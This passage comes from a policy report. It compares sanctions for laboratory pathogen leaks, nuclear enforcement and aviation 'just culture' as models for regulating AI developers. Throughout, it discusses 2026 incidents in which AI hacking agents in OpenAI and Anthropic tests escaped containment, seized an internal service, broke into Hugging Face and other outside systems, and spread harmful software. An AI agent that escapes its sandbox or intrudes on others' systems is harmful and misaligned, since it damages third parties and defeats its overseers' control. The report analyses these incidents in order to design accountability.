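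Responsibility for the drains was badly confused. Waste from the Institute and Merial ran to a treatment plant that the Institute managed. Merial's site director agreed that its waste probably contained live virus, but the Institute's safety officer apparently did not know this. The Institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but none had found the money. Defra also licensed and inspected the site while paying for about 65% of the Institute's work there, so a strict inspection could have left Defra with a bill. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) adds that Merial, the more likely source, had complied with its duty to treat waste before passing it on.

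A similar gap appeared in the United States in 2014, when a researcher found decades-old vials of smallpox in government storage. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reports that reviewers found neither of the two agencies had made any one person fully responsible for the space. At Pirbright and in Irregular's tests for Anthropic, two organisations depended on one barrier, and each could assume that the other was looking after it.

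Merial voluntarily stopped production on 4 August. Three days later the Health and Safety Executive said the Institute could carry on if it followed strict precautions. The government made better drains a condition of the new licence Merial needed to restart. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains again, but the improved drains contained it. Of everything the authorities did in the six cases, this condition has the clearest evidence of having prevented a second escape.

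The victims' compensation depended on whether their animals had been infected or culled. Fourteen farmers sued for a total of £1.5 million, according to The Cattle Site's *Settlement Won in Foot-and-mouth Case*. The Institute and Merial settled with the seven whose livestock had been culled, without admitting liability. The High Court dismissed the other seven claims, according to FarmingUK's *Farmers lose Foot and Mouth case*, because those farmers' animals had never caught the disease and their losses came mainly from the restrictions. The bar on recovering purely economic loss, which defeated their claims, could also limit a claim against an AI developer.

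### How the US Select Agent Program works

In the United States, a laboratory needs the government's permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which can take increasingly severe enforcement measures.

1. Registration: the laboratory must hold a certificate and appoint a "responsible official" to oversee compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will work with the agents.
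2. Inspection: officials visit registered laboratories and can return if problems persist.
3. Reporting: a laboratory must report a release or an exposure immediately and file a formal report within seven days.
4. Correction: a laboratory that breaks the rules has 30 days to fix the problem, or it can volunteer for a longer corrective plan with target dates.
5. Suspension: the program can stop some or all of the work until the laboratory has dealt with its concerns. It can also revoke the registration.
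6. Fines: the program can refer serious violations to other officials, who can seek up to $250,000 per violation from a person and $500,000 from an organisation.
7. Criminal referral: the FBI investigates suspected crimes, which can bring up to five years in prison.

The Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory as a first step, and the suspension is itself a reason to refer the laboratory for fines, according to the program's *Compliance Infographics*. The copy of the federal rules at CustomsMobile allows a suspension if a laboratory does not meet the requirements or if one is necessary to protect public health and safety, so officials don't need to wait until somebody is hurt. In one letter, *Suspension of Registration* (2021), the program suspended a laboratory that same day and told it to stop all select-agent work immediately and lock the material away.

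Fines are slower and involve more bargaining. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) handles many of them. According to the archived records in its *Select Agents and Toxins*, every party that settled had contested the allegations and denied liability.

### Texas A&M and the CDC

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a long, feverish bacterial illness, after climbing into a test chamber to disinfect it. The Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that she was off sick for several weeks before her own doctor identified the disease. In April three colleagues tested positive for exposure to Q fever, another disease on the government's list.

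Texas A&M did not report the *Brucella* case for a year. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Federal Agencies Investigate Bioweapons Exposure at Texas A&M* says a watchdog group in Austin obtained the documents that revealed the infections. A university official said in its defence that its health policy had not required staff to report mere exposure to Q fever, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. That defence does not cover the *Brucella* infection, which had made someone ill.

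Federal inspectors then found other problems at Texas A&M, including missing vials, and the CDC suspended the university's select-agent work in 2007. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a record $1 million fine. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that the inspector general's spokesman counted more than a dozen violations. At up to $500,000 per violation, the fine could have exceeded $6 million.

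The suspension probably put more pressure on the university than the fine did. It had lasted seven months by the time of the settlement, and the university's president said she would pay the fine promptly in the hope that the CDC would lift the suspension, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). But inspectors still had to return and check the repairs first.

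In 2014, staff in a high-security CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories without making sure the bacteria were dead. On 13 June, a scientist noticed unexpected growth on a plate kept from the same work. The CDC told Congress that the plate had been treated for ten minutes, whereas the samples sent out had been treated for 24 hours. Live anthrax may therefore have left the high-security laboratory, but this was not certain.

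More than 80 CDC employees might have come into contact with live anthrax in 2014, but none became ill. The agency concluded that it was extremely unlikely anyone had been exposed, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident* (2014). It still closed the laboratory on 16 June and replaced its head, Nature World News' *Anthrax Scare Exposes Mistakes, Closes 2 Labs* (2014) reported. In July, CDC managers also learned that a bird-flu sample sent to outside researchers in March contained a much more dangerous strain. The agency then stopped all biological material from leaving its high-security laboratories.

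AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reported that these measures halted the supply of test materials that state laboratories could use in a biological emergency. Because the CDC helps run the Select Agent Program, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture examined the anthrax incident, a separation between inspector and inspected that Pirbright lacked.

### Brucellosis in Lanzhou

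The largest of the six outbreaks began in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in July and August 2019, when a factory making animal vaccines used expired disinfectant. The disinfectant failed to kill all the *Brucella* bacteria in the factory's exhaust, and the wind carried the surviving bacteria to people nearby.

The factory did not raise the alarm. In November 2019 a researcher at a veterinary institute less than 500 metres away found infected laboratory mice, and two students then tested positive, according to AsiaNews (2020). Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020) reported that by the end of November 2020 the city had tested about 70,000 residents and found signs of infection in 10,528, more than 50 times the number officials had acknowledged in December 2019. Not all of these people were ill, but thousands of patients missed the period when treatment works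 best because they were diagnosed late, according to a Caixin investigation summarised in *Northwest China's Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year's Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020).

The factory stopped production in December 2019 and lost its licence to make the vaccine. The company warned or dismissed eight people, according to Global Times' *10,528 residents test positive for brucellosis in Lanzhou after Brucella leakage*. Workers had dismantled the plant by October 2020, when a replacement site was almost ready, so the closure did not end the business.

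A compensation fund for victims of the Lanzhou brucellosis leak reached 25 million yuan ($3.8 million), according to Shine's *Factory raises US$3.8m for victims of disease leak*. Divided equally among everyone who tested positive, that would be about $360 each. The factory's parent company lost far more in market value, $248 million, after news of the outbreak's true extent, according to Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis News Wipes Out $248 Million of China Animal Husbandry Value* (2020).

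### Harm, fault and concealment

| Case | Likely cause | Harm | Who noticed first | Consequences for the institution | Consequences for leaders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | Unsafe handling of smallpox; route unproven | 2 ill, 1 of them died | Doctors | Prosecution, which failed | No sanction known |
| Beijing, 2004 | SARS virus that staff wrongly believed dead | 11 infected, 1 of them died | A hospital | Institute sealed off | Five leaders lost their posts |
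| Texas A&M, 2006–2008 | Unsafe cleaning of a test chamber (*Brucella* case) | 1 ill, 3 exposed | The researcher's doctor | Suspension of at least seven months; $1 million | None in the settlement |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Leaking drains | 8 farms infected; perhaps £100 million lost | A vet | Production halt, new licence conditions, settlement with seven farmers | No sanction known |
| CDC, 2014 | Anthrax not reliably killed | More than 80 possibly exposed, none ill | A scientist in the laboratory | Laboratory closed; transfers stopped | Head of the laboratory replaced |
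| Lanzhou, 2019 | Expired disinfectant | 10,528 infected | Researchers nearby | Plant closed, licence withdrawn, compensation fund | Eight warned or dismissed |

More harm did not lead to harsher sanctions. The CDC closed a laboratory and replaced its head although nobody had fallen ill, while the University of Birmingham went to court after a death but was not convicted. Texas A&M paid a record fine over one illness and three exposures. That fine was more than a quarter of the compensation fund in Lanzhou, where over 10,000 people were infected.

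Fault explains a little more about who faced consequences. In Beijing the ministry blamed negligence and removed the people in charge. At Pirbright the owners and regulator of the drains had known for years that the pipes needed replacing, but no individual is publicly known to have lost a job over it. Several organisations shared the fault there, so each could blame the others.

Texas A&M's fine, at least 20 times the usual amount, is the best evidence that concealment brings a heavier penalty. In a smaller case that fits the same pattern, a Missouri company paid $110,000 over three unauthorised transfers and paperwork that wrongly indicated two of them had not yet happened, according to HHS OIG. But both cases involved several violations, so it is impossible to say how much of each penalty was for silence or false records. Lanzhou is a counterexample, because city officials were slow to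 disclose the outbreak, while the eight people punished all came from the company.

The authorities' powers seem to explain the outcomes better than harm, fault or concealment does. Prosecutors in Birmingham had to prove a crime and failed, while officials who controlled a licence, a budget or a senior appointment could act on much weaker evidence. This would also explain why suspensions outnumbered fines. Some or all work stopped in at least five of the six cases, but only Texas A&M is known to have paid a fine to a regulator. These are famous failures, though, and routine violations may more often end in a modest settlement.

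### How far the comparison with AI holds

A regulator can list pathogens because a vial of anthrax is about equally dangerous in any laboratory. The danger of an AI model depends on its training, the tools it can use and which safeguards are on, so a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. Registering activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, would make more sense. Even then, approvals could become outdated, as happened in Birmingham, where the staff and methods in Bedson's laboratory changed after it was approved. AI developers change their models and test environments far more often than Bedson changed his laboratory.

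Suspension is the sanction most worth copying, but it only works if developers need permission to operate, and no American law requires a permit before a developer tests a hacking model. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its 11-day pause in September 2026, whereas Texas A&M was still waiting for the CDC's approval to resume after seven months. A regulator might hesitate to suspend an AI developer for that long, because the developer could lose its lead over its rivals. A partial suspension, which the Select Agent Program also allows, would be easier to use because it could stop a developer's hacking tests while letting the rest of its work continue.

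An AI agent is also much easier to stop than a pathogen. Nobody could recall the bacteria after they left the factory in Lanzhou, but a developer can end an agent's run remotely. This helps only if the developer knows what the agent is doing, and OpenAI did not know during the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping an agent also does not undo its actions. Ending the test would not have removed the harmful software that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had already spread to outside systems.

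Linking an AI agent to its victims can be easier or harder than linking a pathogen to its victims, depending on whether the developer searches its records. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence, they identified the source within a day by matching login credentials. At Pirbright, investigators could not tell from genetic sequencing which of two laboratories on the same site was the source. But outsiders can investigate an outbreak without the laboratory's help. Lanzhou's residents needed only a blood test to find out whether they had been infected, whereas at least two victims of Anthropic's models learned of the break-ins only because the company searched its logs.

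## How do nuclear and aviation regulators match the consequence to the fault?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors and civilian radioactive materials, publishes the steps it follows to set a fine, whereas American laboratories that mishandle dangerous pathogens usually negotiate theirs. Aviation regulators rely less on fines and forgive many honest mistakes so that people will report them.

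### How the NRC grades a violation

The NRC first published its Enforcement Policy in 1980, and the latest revision took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026). The policy describes how the agency intends to act but is not a regulation, so the agency may depart from it in a particular case. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated (more serious) actions in 2025.

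A case starts with a violation of a specific requirement. Staff then weigh four factors, which appear in Wright's *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the text that the agency's chairman approved, with some edits, for the revision:

- Actual consequences, such as a release of radiation or the loss of an important safety barrier.
- Potential consequences, if the violation made a serious accident or security failure credible.
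- Effects on oversight. A late or inaccurate report counts here even if the company made an innocent mistake, because the NRC depends on the records that companies keep.
- Willfulness, which covers "careless disregard" for requirements as well as deliberate violations. Careless disregard is close to recklessness.

The result is a severity level, which determines how much of the base penalty applies.

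| Level | Consequences, actual or possible | Example | Share of base penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A safety system fails when a serious event calls for it | 100% |
| II | Significant | A safety system could not have worked for an extended period | 80% |
| III | Moderate | A safety system could not have worked for a fairly short period | 50% |
| IV | More than minor | Little or no potential for harm | Normally no penalty |

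Violations below level IV are minor, and a company must correct them but normally faces no enforcement action. For a level IV violation, a company with a good system for correcting its own problems usually gets only an entry in an inspection report.

NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* explains that a company may face escalated action even if no accident happened. The agency considers whether the company had adequate control of the situation. A violation can be level I, the highest level, if a slight change in conditions would probably have led to harm, the potential consequences were substantial, and only luck prevented the harm. By contrast, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 require actual harm.

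This approach gives officials a lot of discretion. Industry commenters complained that terms such as "realistic likelihood" were subjective, but the staff kept them. Crowell (2025), in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, accepts that the policy leaves room for judgement but wants severity tied as closely as possible to risk.

The NRC also holds a licensed company responsible for its contractors' violations. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have answered to a regulator for the test environments Irregular built, without anyone having to show that it had chosen or supervised Irregular carelessly.

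### From a severity level to a fine

The base penalty depends mainly on how much harm a type of licensee could do, and secondarily on what it can afford. A reactor operator therefore faces a much higher base penalty than a small firm that uses a radioactive gauge. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* gives the legal maximum as $372,240 per violation per day, and the base for a power reactor is close to that.

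Staff then work through four questions.

1. Has the NRC taken escalated action against this company in the past two years, or within its last two inspections if that period is longer? If it has not, and the violation is level III and not wilful, staff skip the second question.
2. Does the company deserve credit for identifying the problem?
3. Did it correct the problem promptly and comprehensively?
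4. Do the circumstances justify a different result?

The first three questions produce one of three amounts. In the table, "base" means the base penalty after the reduction for severity.

| | Prompt and comprehensive correction | Inadequate correction |
|---|---|---|
| First level III violation, not wilful | No penalty | Base |
| Any other escalated case, with identification credit | No penalty | Base |
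| Any other escalated case, without identification credit | Base | Double the base |

A company that finds and properly fixes its own serious problem may therefore pay no penalty, although staff can still impose one under the fourth question.

A company that finds a problem before it causes an event normally gets identification credit, even if it missed earlier chances to find it. A contractor's discovery counts as the company's own. After an event, NRC staff consider how easy the problem was to discover and whether the company missed opportunities to find it. According to the staff, a missed opportunity should not count against a company that was already taking reasonable action in a reasonable time, even if a second failure happened before it had finished.

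When staff assess a company's correction of a problem, they examine both the immediate response and the long-term repair. They also have to decide the date from which to measure the response. This may be the date the company received information from an outside assessor or a manufacturer, even if the company did not understand the problem until later.

Lost radioactive material is the closest parallel to an escaped AI agent. Under *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the base penalty for losing certain material should be three times the average cost of proper disposal, so a company can't save money by losing material it should have paid to get rid of. If the company recovers the material quickly and with little risk to the public, staff may reduce or drop the penalty. But if the company was slow to notice the loss, staff normally consider a penalty even after a successful recovery.

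Companies can also settle through mediation. The NRC may reduce a penalty in return for broader repairs than it would normally require, which Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) describes as a longstanding expectation. For example, a company with several reactors might have to make the same change at all of them.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosive coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt and the reactor had been running normally, but the NRC considers the incident serious because one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world had nearly failed.

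The NRC had come close to stopping the plant earlier. After cracks appeared at other reactors in 2001, it wanted plants of this type to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, argued that Davis-Besse could safely run longer, and the NRC let it continue until February 2002. Federal prosecutors later alleged that employees had lied about past inspections. According to the Department of Justice, the employees claimed engineers had been able to examine areas of the lid that nobody could inspect, and two of them sent the NRC photographs with misleading captions.

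In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. Of this, $5 million was for restarting the Davis-Besse plant in May 2000 and operating it without finding and stopping the leak, according to ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator*. A fine can rise this far above the ordinary base penalty when a violation lasts many months and the agency uses its discretion. The NRC imposes no fine for most reactor violations. It rates them green, white, yellow or red according to risk and inspects the plant more as the rating worsens. The Davis-Besse leak was rated red, the worst rating, according to the watchdog Good Jobs First.

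In January 2006 the operator agreed to a much larger criminal settlement, paying $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. Good Jobs First reports that the company admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. The company also had to help prosecute three men charged over those statements, according to Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* adds that a fourth man, the design engineer Prasoon Goyal, made his own agreement to avoid prosecution.

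The individual penalties were light. Juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, and acquitted Rodney Cook, a contractor. Geisen and Siemaszko both received probation and small fines. Geisen's probation lasted three years and included four months' confinement at home. The NRC had separately banned him from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing board lifted the ban. The NRC's rule required actual knowledge that the statements were false, and the board was not convinced that Geisen had it. The jury could have convicted him without finding actual knowledge if it found that he had deliberately avoided the truth.

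The false statements cost the company about five times as much as the NRC's fine, and the two together came to $33.45 million. But the reactor was out of service for two years, and the repairs and replacement electricity reportedly cost about $600 million. As at Texas A&M, the shutdown was by far the heavier consequence, and the operator needed the regulator's approval to restart.

### How just culture separates error from recklessness

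The NRC's policy grades companies, while aviation regulators usually deal with a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who has made a mistake and must decide whether to tell anyone. A policy called just culture protects people who report honest mistakes and punishes only reckless or deliberate conduct. European law adopted the idea in 2014, protecting aviation workers whose decisions were in keeping with their training and experience, but not those who were grossly negligent, broke rules wilfully or did damage on purpose.

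The best-known test comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. In a 1997 book he proposed a sequence of questions:

- Did the person intend both the act and the harm? That is sabotage.
- Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs without a medical reason?
- Did the person knowingly break a safe procedure? If so, was the procedure available, clear and workable? If everyone ignores an unworkable rule, much of the fault is with whoever wrote it.
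- Would a colleague with similar skills have done the same in the same situation? Safety specialists call this the substitution test, and a "yes" suggests that punishing the person would achieve little.
- Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history may point to a need for training or a different job.

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, sorted conduct into three groups: slips, which call for support; risky habits that the person no longer sees as risky, which call for coaching; and recklessness, which calls for punishment. The response does not depend on how much damage followed, so a mechanic whose slip causes a crash gets the same treatment as one whose identical slip does no harm.

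The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that OpenAI's test could continue would probably pass the substitution test, because other responders working under the same default might well have read the alert the same way. The decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because responders had learned two days earlier that agents had taken control of an internal service. An investigator could call the decision reckless only if the person who approved the restart knew about the takeover and understood that agents might escape again.

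Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that organisations should worry more about who draws the line between honest and reckless conduct than about where to draw it. An employer has an interest in blaming a junior engineer, and people who know how an event ended tend to think the warnings were clearer than they were. OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes has this weakness because OpenAI also decides which mistakes were honest.

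### Reporting to NASA and the FAA's Compliance Program

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier and reported it to their employer, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

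Anyone involved in aviation can report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database, and returns a dated slip to the sender as proof. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence against the sender. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will waive a fine or suspension if:

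- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot therefore gets no protection by reporting a crash, and the scheme collects mainly near misses and minor mistakes. Researchers have struggled to measure how much the scheme's protection increases reporting or prevents accidents.

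The waiver covers only individuals. Companies have a separate disclosure scheme, under which an airline can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA about an inadvertent violation before the agency finds it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. A similar scheme would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face had already published news of it when OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

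Since 2015 the FAA has also treated most honest mistakes more gently, even if no one reported them through a reporting scheme. Under what it now calls its Compliance Program, inspectors respond to a simple error, a misunderstanding or a flawed procedure with counselling, training or a change to the procedure. They still take formal enforcement action when someone acted intentionally or recklessly, or will not fix the problem. The program makes it less risky to be candid, but the FAA decides which violations were honest, and critics can reasonably ask whether a regulator will be too lenient with companies it deals with every day.

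### Why accident investigators do not punish

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, leads the investigation after a serious crash. The NTSB is an independent agency that determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or order an airline to stop flying. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame must be separate.

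Accident investigation is kept separate from punishment partly because witnesses speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. Looking for a culprit can also end an inquiry too soon, once the investigator has found a broken rule and the person who broke it. The regulator may also have contributed to the accident. Before a 1974 crash, pilots and controllers had different ideas about who had to keep an aircraft clear of high ground once a controller had cleared it for its approach. The FAA had not settled the question, so an FAA investigation would have had to criticise the agency itself.

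Separating investigation from punishment doesn't give anyone immunity, because the FAA and prosecutors can gather their own evidence and act on it. If the Attorney General and the NTSB's chair decide that a crash may have been a crime, the FBI leads the investigation. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions from civil suits for damages, though victims can often use the facts its investigators collect. The separation is incomplete, because the NTSB hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has punished.

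No investigator like the NTSB examined the AI incidents of 2026. METR could not punish OpenAI, but it also could not demand evidence, and OpenAI chose which dates METR examined. The NTSB can issue subpoenas and decides for itself what to publish. California was investigating in order to sue, and its complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a developer's lawyers may advise disclosing less in the next technical report. An independent board could reduce that risk if it could compel evidence and courts could not use its conclusions to award damages. The state would still need to be able to collect the developer's logs separately, or the developer could use the board's investigation as a reason to withhold them.

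### The Hugging Face incident under the nuclear procedure

Applying the NRC's procedure to the July attack requires some invented rules:

- OpenAI needs a licence to test hacking agents, and the licence requires it to keep them inside the test environment.
- The regulator treats the escape on 8 July and everything up to 13 July as one violation lasting six days.
- OpenAI has no earlier escalated violations.
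- The base penalty is $372,240, the legal maximum for one violation on one day.

The first step is to rate the severity, and level II seems fairest. The containment failed when it was needed, and the agents gained administrator-level access to another company's systems, which supports level I. But the known damage was moderate, since the only customer content they reached was five datasets, and another regulator could reasonably choose level III. Level II seems fairer than III because the agents could probably have done serious damage with their access, and mostly their interest in the test's scoring limited the harm.

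Whether the failure was willful is in dispute. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the early signs, but its responders knew that agents had seized a service. If whoever approved the restart also knew this and gave little thought to the risk of another escape, the regulator could find careless disregard. If that person never learned this, the failure looks more like poor communication.

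OpenAI would probably not get identification credit. Accounts differ on how the company learned of its agents' role, but Hugging Face detected the break-in first. OpenAI also had warnings on about 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. It could reply that it was already taking reasonable action, because it had blocked the flaw found on 5 July and the agents used a new one. That reply would be stronger if the second escape had happened while the tests were still stopped, but OpenAI had decided the repair was good enough and restarted them.

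Whether OpenAI gets credit for correction depends partly on when the regulator decides. In August, a regulator would probably have given credit because OpenAI had halted the models, added monitoring and helped Hugging Face. By October, it would also have known that another model had reached the internet on 20 September through a configuration error, which suggests the repairs were too narrow. OpenAI's first response also looks slow if the regulator measures it from 27 June instead of 20 July.

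| Version of the facts | Severity | Identification credit | Correction credit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate consequences, no careless disregard, good repairs | III | Not considered | Yes | None |
| The same, but with careless disregard | III | No | Yes | $186,120 |
| Significant consequences, good repairs | II | No | Yes | $297,792 |
| Significant consequences, repairs too slow or too narrow | II | No | No | $595,584 |
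| Hypothetical: OpenAI catches the agents on 8 July, before they enter Hugging Face | II, as a near miss | Yes | Yes | None |

The doubled penalty is above the daily maximum, but the regulator could impose it because the violation lasted more than one day.

If OpenAI had missed no warnings, it would have a stronger claim to identification credit and a later start to the clock, and careless disregard would be hard to show. The penalty could then fall to zero, even at level II. The warnings therefore matter more to the result than the novelty of the flaw the agents used.

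The penalty depends only partly on whether the victim found the problem first. At level II, OpenAI would pay at least $297,792 because Hugging Face found the intruders, whereas a company that caught and stopped its own agents could have paid nothing. In a first level III case without willfulness, staff don't consider who identified the problem, so OpenAI would pay nothing even though Hugging Face had to find the intruders itself. The lost-material rules would close this gap, because under them the regulator would normally consider a penalty solely for OpenAI's failure to notice for more than a week that its agents were loose.

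Reporting would be judged separately. The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report something it did not know about, so OpenAI would not normally be cited for the days before 20 July. But it knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If the licence required OpenAI to report that, not realising it was reportable would normally be no defence.

The exercise cannot show what OpenAI deserved to pay, because it assumes a violation of an invented rule. No American regulator licenses tests of hacking agents. The NRC also supports its severity levels with more than 40 pages of examples, from reactor operations to the transport of radioactive material, and engineers have studied for decades how reactors fail. But there is no agreed way to estimate what the July agents would have done with access to a hospital's network. The choice between levels II and III is therefore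 partly a guess, and in the table it can decide whether OpenAI pays at all. The facts also come largely from OpenAI, whereas the NRC has inspectors and investigators to check a company's account.

The penalty steps also don't determine when testing may resume. The NRC handles that separately, and can order a shutdown if a failure of controls is bad enough to raise doubts about the company's ability to protect the public. A regulator with that power might have kept OpenAI's cyber tests stopped after 5 July, when the company restarted them in two days.

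## Do penalties prevent failures, or discourage people from reporting them?

Nuclear regulators fine companies partly to make them take more care, while aviation regulators forgive honest mistakes because people hide mistakes they would be punished for. Researchers have tested both ideas, though not on AI developers. The best evidence on penalties comes from ordinary workplaces, and the evidence on reporting comes mostly from aviation and hospitals.

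### Inspections and fines in ordinary workplaces

Inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident, which makes the effect of an inspection hard to measure. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates what the inspection achieved.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones. After inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true reduction in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

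The study was less random than its title suggests. The researchers did not know which employers were in the draw but not picked, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, therefore rated the causal evidence as "moderate".

The same team then studied a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose among the country's most hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those the lottery put on the inspection list had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those it left off. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time, so the foundation called it suggestive.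 For the same programme, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Much of the gap is probably because the first figure measures the effect of being listed and the second the effect of being inspected. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the listed workplaces, and they later visited about a quarter of the unlisted ones.

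These studies cannot separate the effect of the fine from that of the visit, since an inspector also points out hazards that a manager may not have noticed. *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?* (Gray and Scholz, 1993) comes closer to separating them. It followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. But the penalties were not assigned at random, and a plant unsafe enough to be penalized may have had more room to improve.

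Reviews of this research differ in their conclusions. One by the Institute for Work and Health found strong evidence that actual penalties reduce injuries but mixed evidence that the threat of an inspection does, according to Claims Journal (2015). A 2013 review by Cochrane, a network known for strict standards of evidence, found the studies too weak and inconsistent for a firm conclusion, according to Public Health Law Research. The later federal lottery results make it more likely that inspections do some good.

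The evidence that punishment reduces offending is weaker outside workplace safety. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues gathered 265 studies on offences that included fraud, price-fixing and pollution. Across ten comparisons of companies, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and less offending was 0.083, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across six studies of combined measures, such as penalties with inspections, the correlation was 0.114, which was distinguishable from zero. They concluded that only combinations had a consistent effect, and that it was small.

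The review doesn't show that a mixture works better than punishment alone, because the two correlations are close and their margins of error overlap almost entirely. A correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending, and the true effects may be even smaller, because studies with weaker methods tended to find larger deterrent effects. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up covering 58 studies, found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and even that result was inconsistent.

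### Why injury studies say little about rare disasters

Researchers could detect a 9% effect because workplace injuries are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in injuries, a study needs roughly 1,500 injuries in the uninspected group. Regulators won't be able to detect a similar effect on attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because they will never have that many to count.

The rate of minor injuries can also be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of ordinary injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions. An AI developer could similarly eliminate hundreds of minor lapses, such as agents opening forbidden web pages, without becoming less likely to have a severe one.

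Near misses are more numerous than disasters, so a regulator could count those. But the count depends on whether people report them.

### Publicity as a penalty

Publicity, as well as fines, can deter other companies. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it proposed a fine above a cutoff of about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened near workplaces fined just above the cutoff with what happened near those fined just below it. These workplaces are much alike, so the comparison gives stronger evidence than one between good and bad employers.

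Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one release. Injuries at other workplaces fell too. However, the improvement occurred only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. Most AI researchers have no union, but they can easily move to a competitor, so publicity might put pressure on their employers through the risk of losing staff.

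OSHA's inspectors had found these violations themselves, so the employers could not have hidden them by staying quiet. Publicity has a very different effect when the information comes from the people who made the mistake.

### Denmark's law and the Schiphol prosecution

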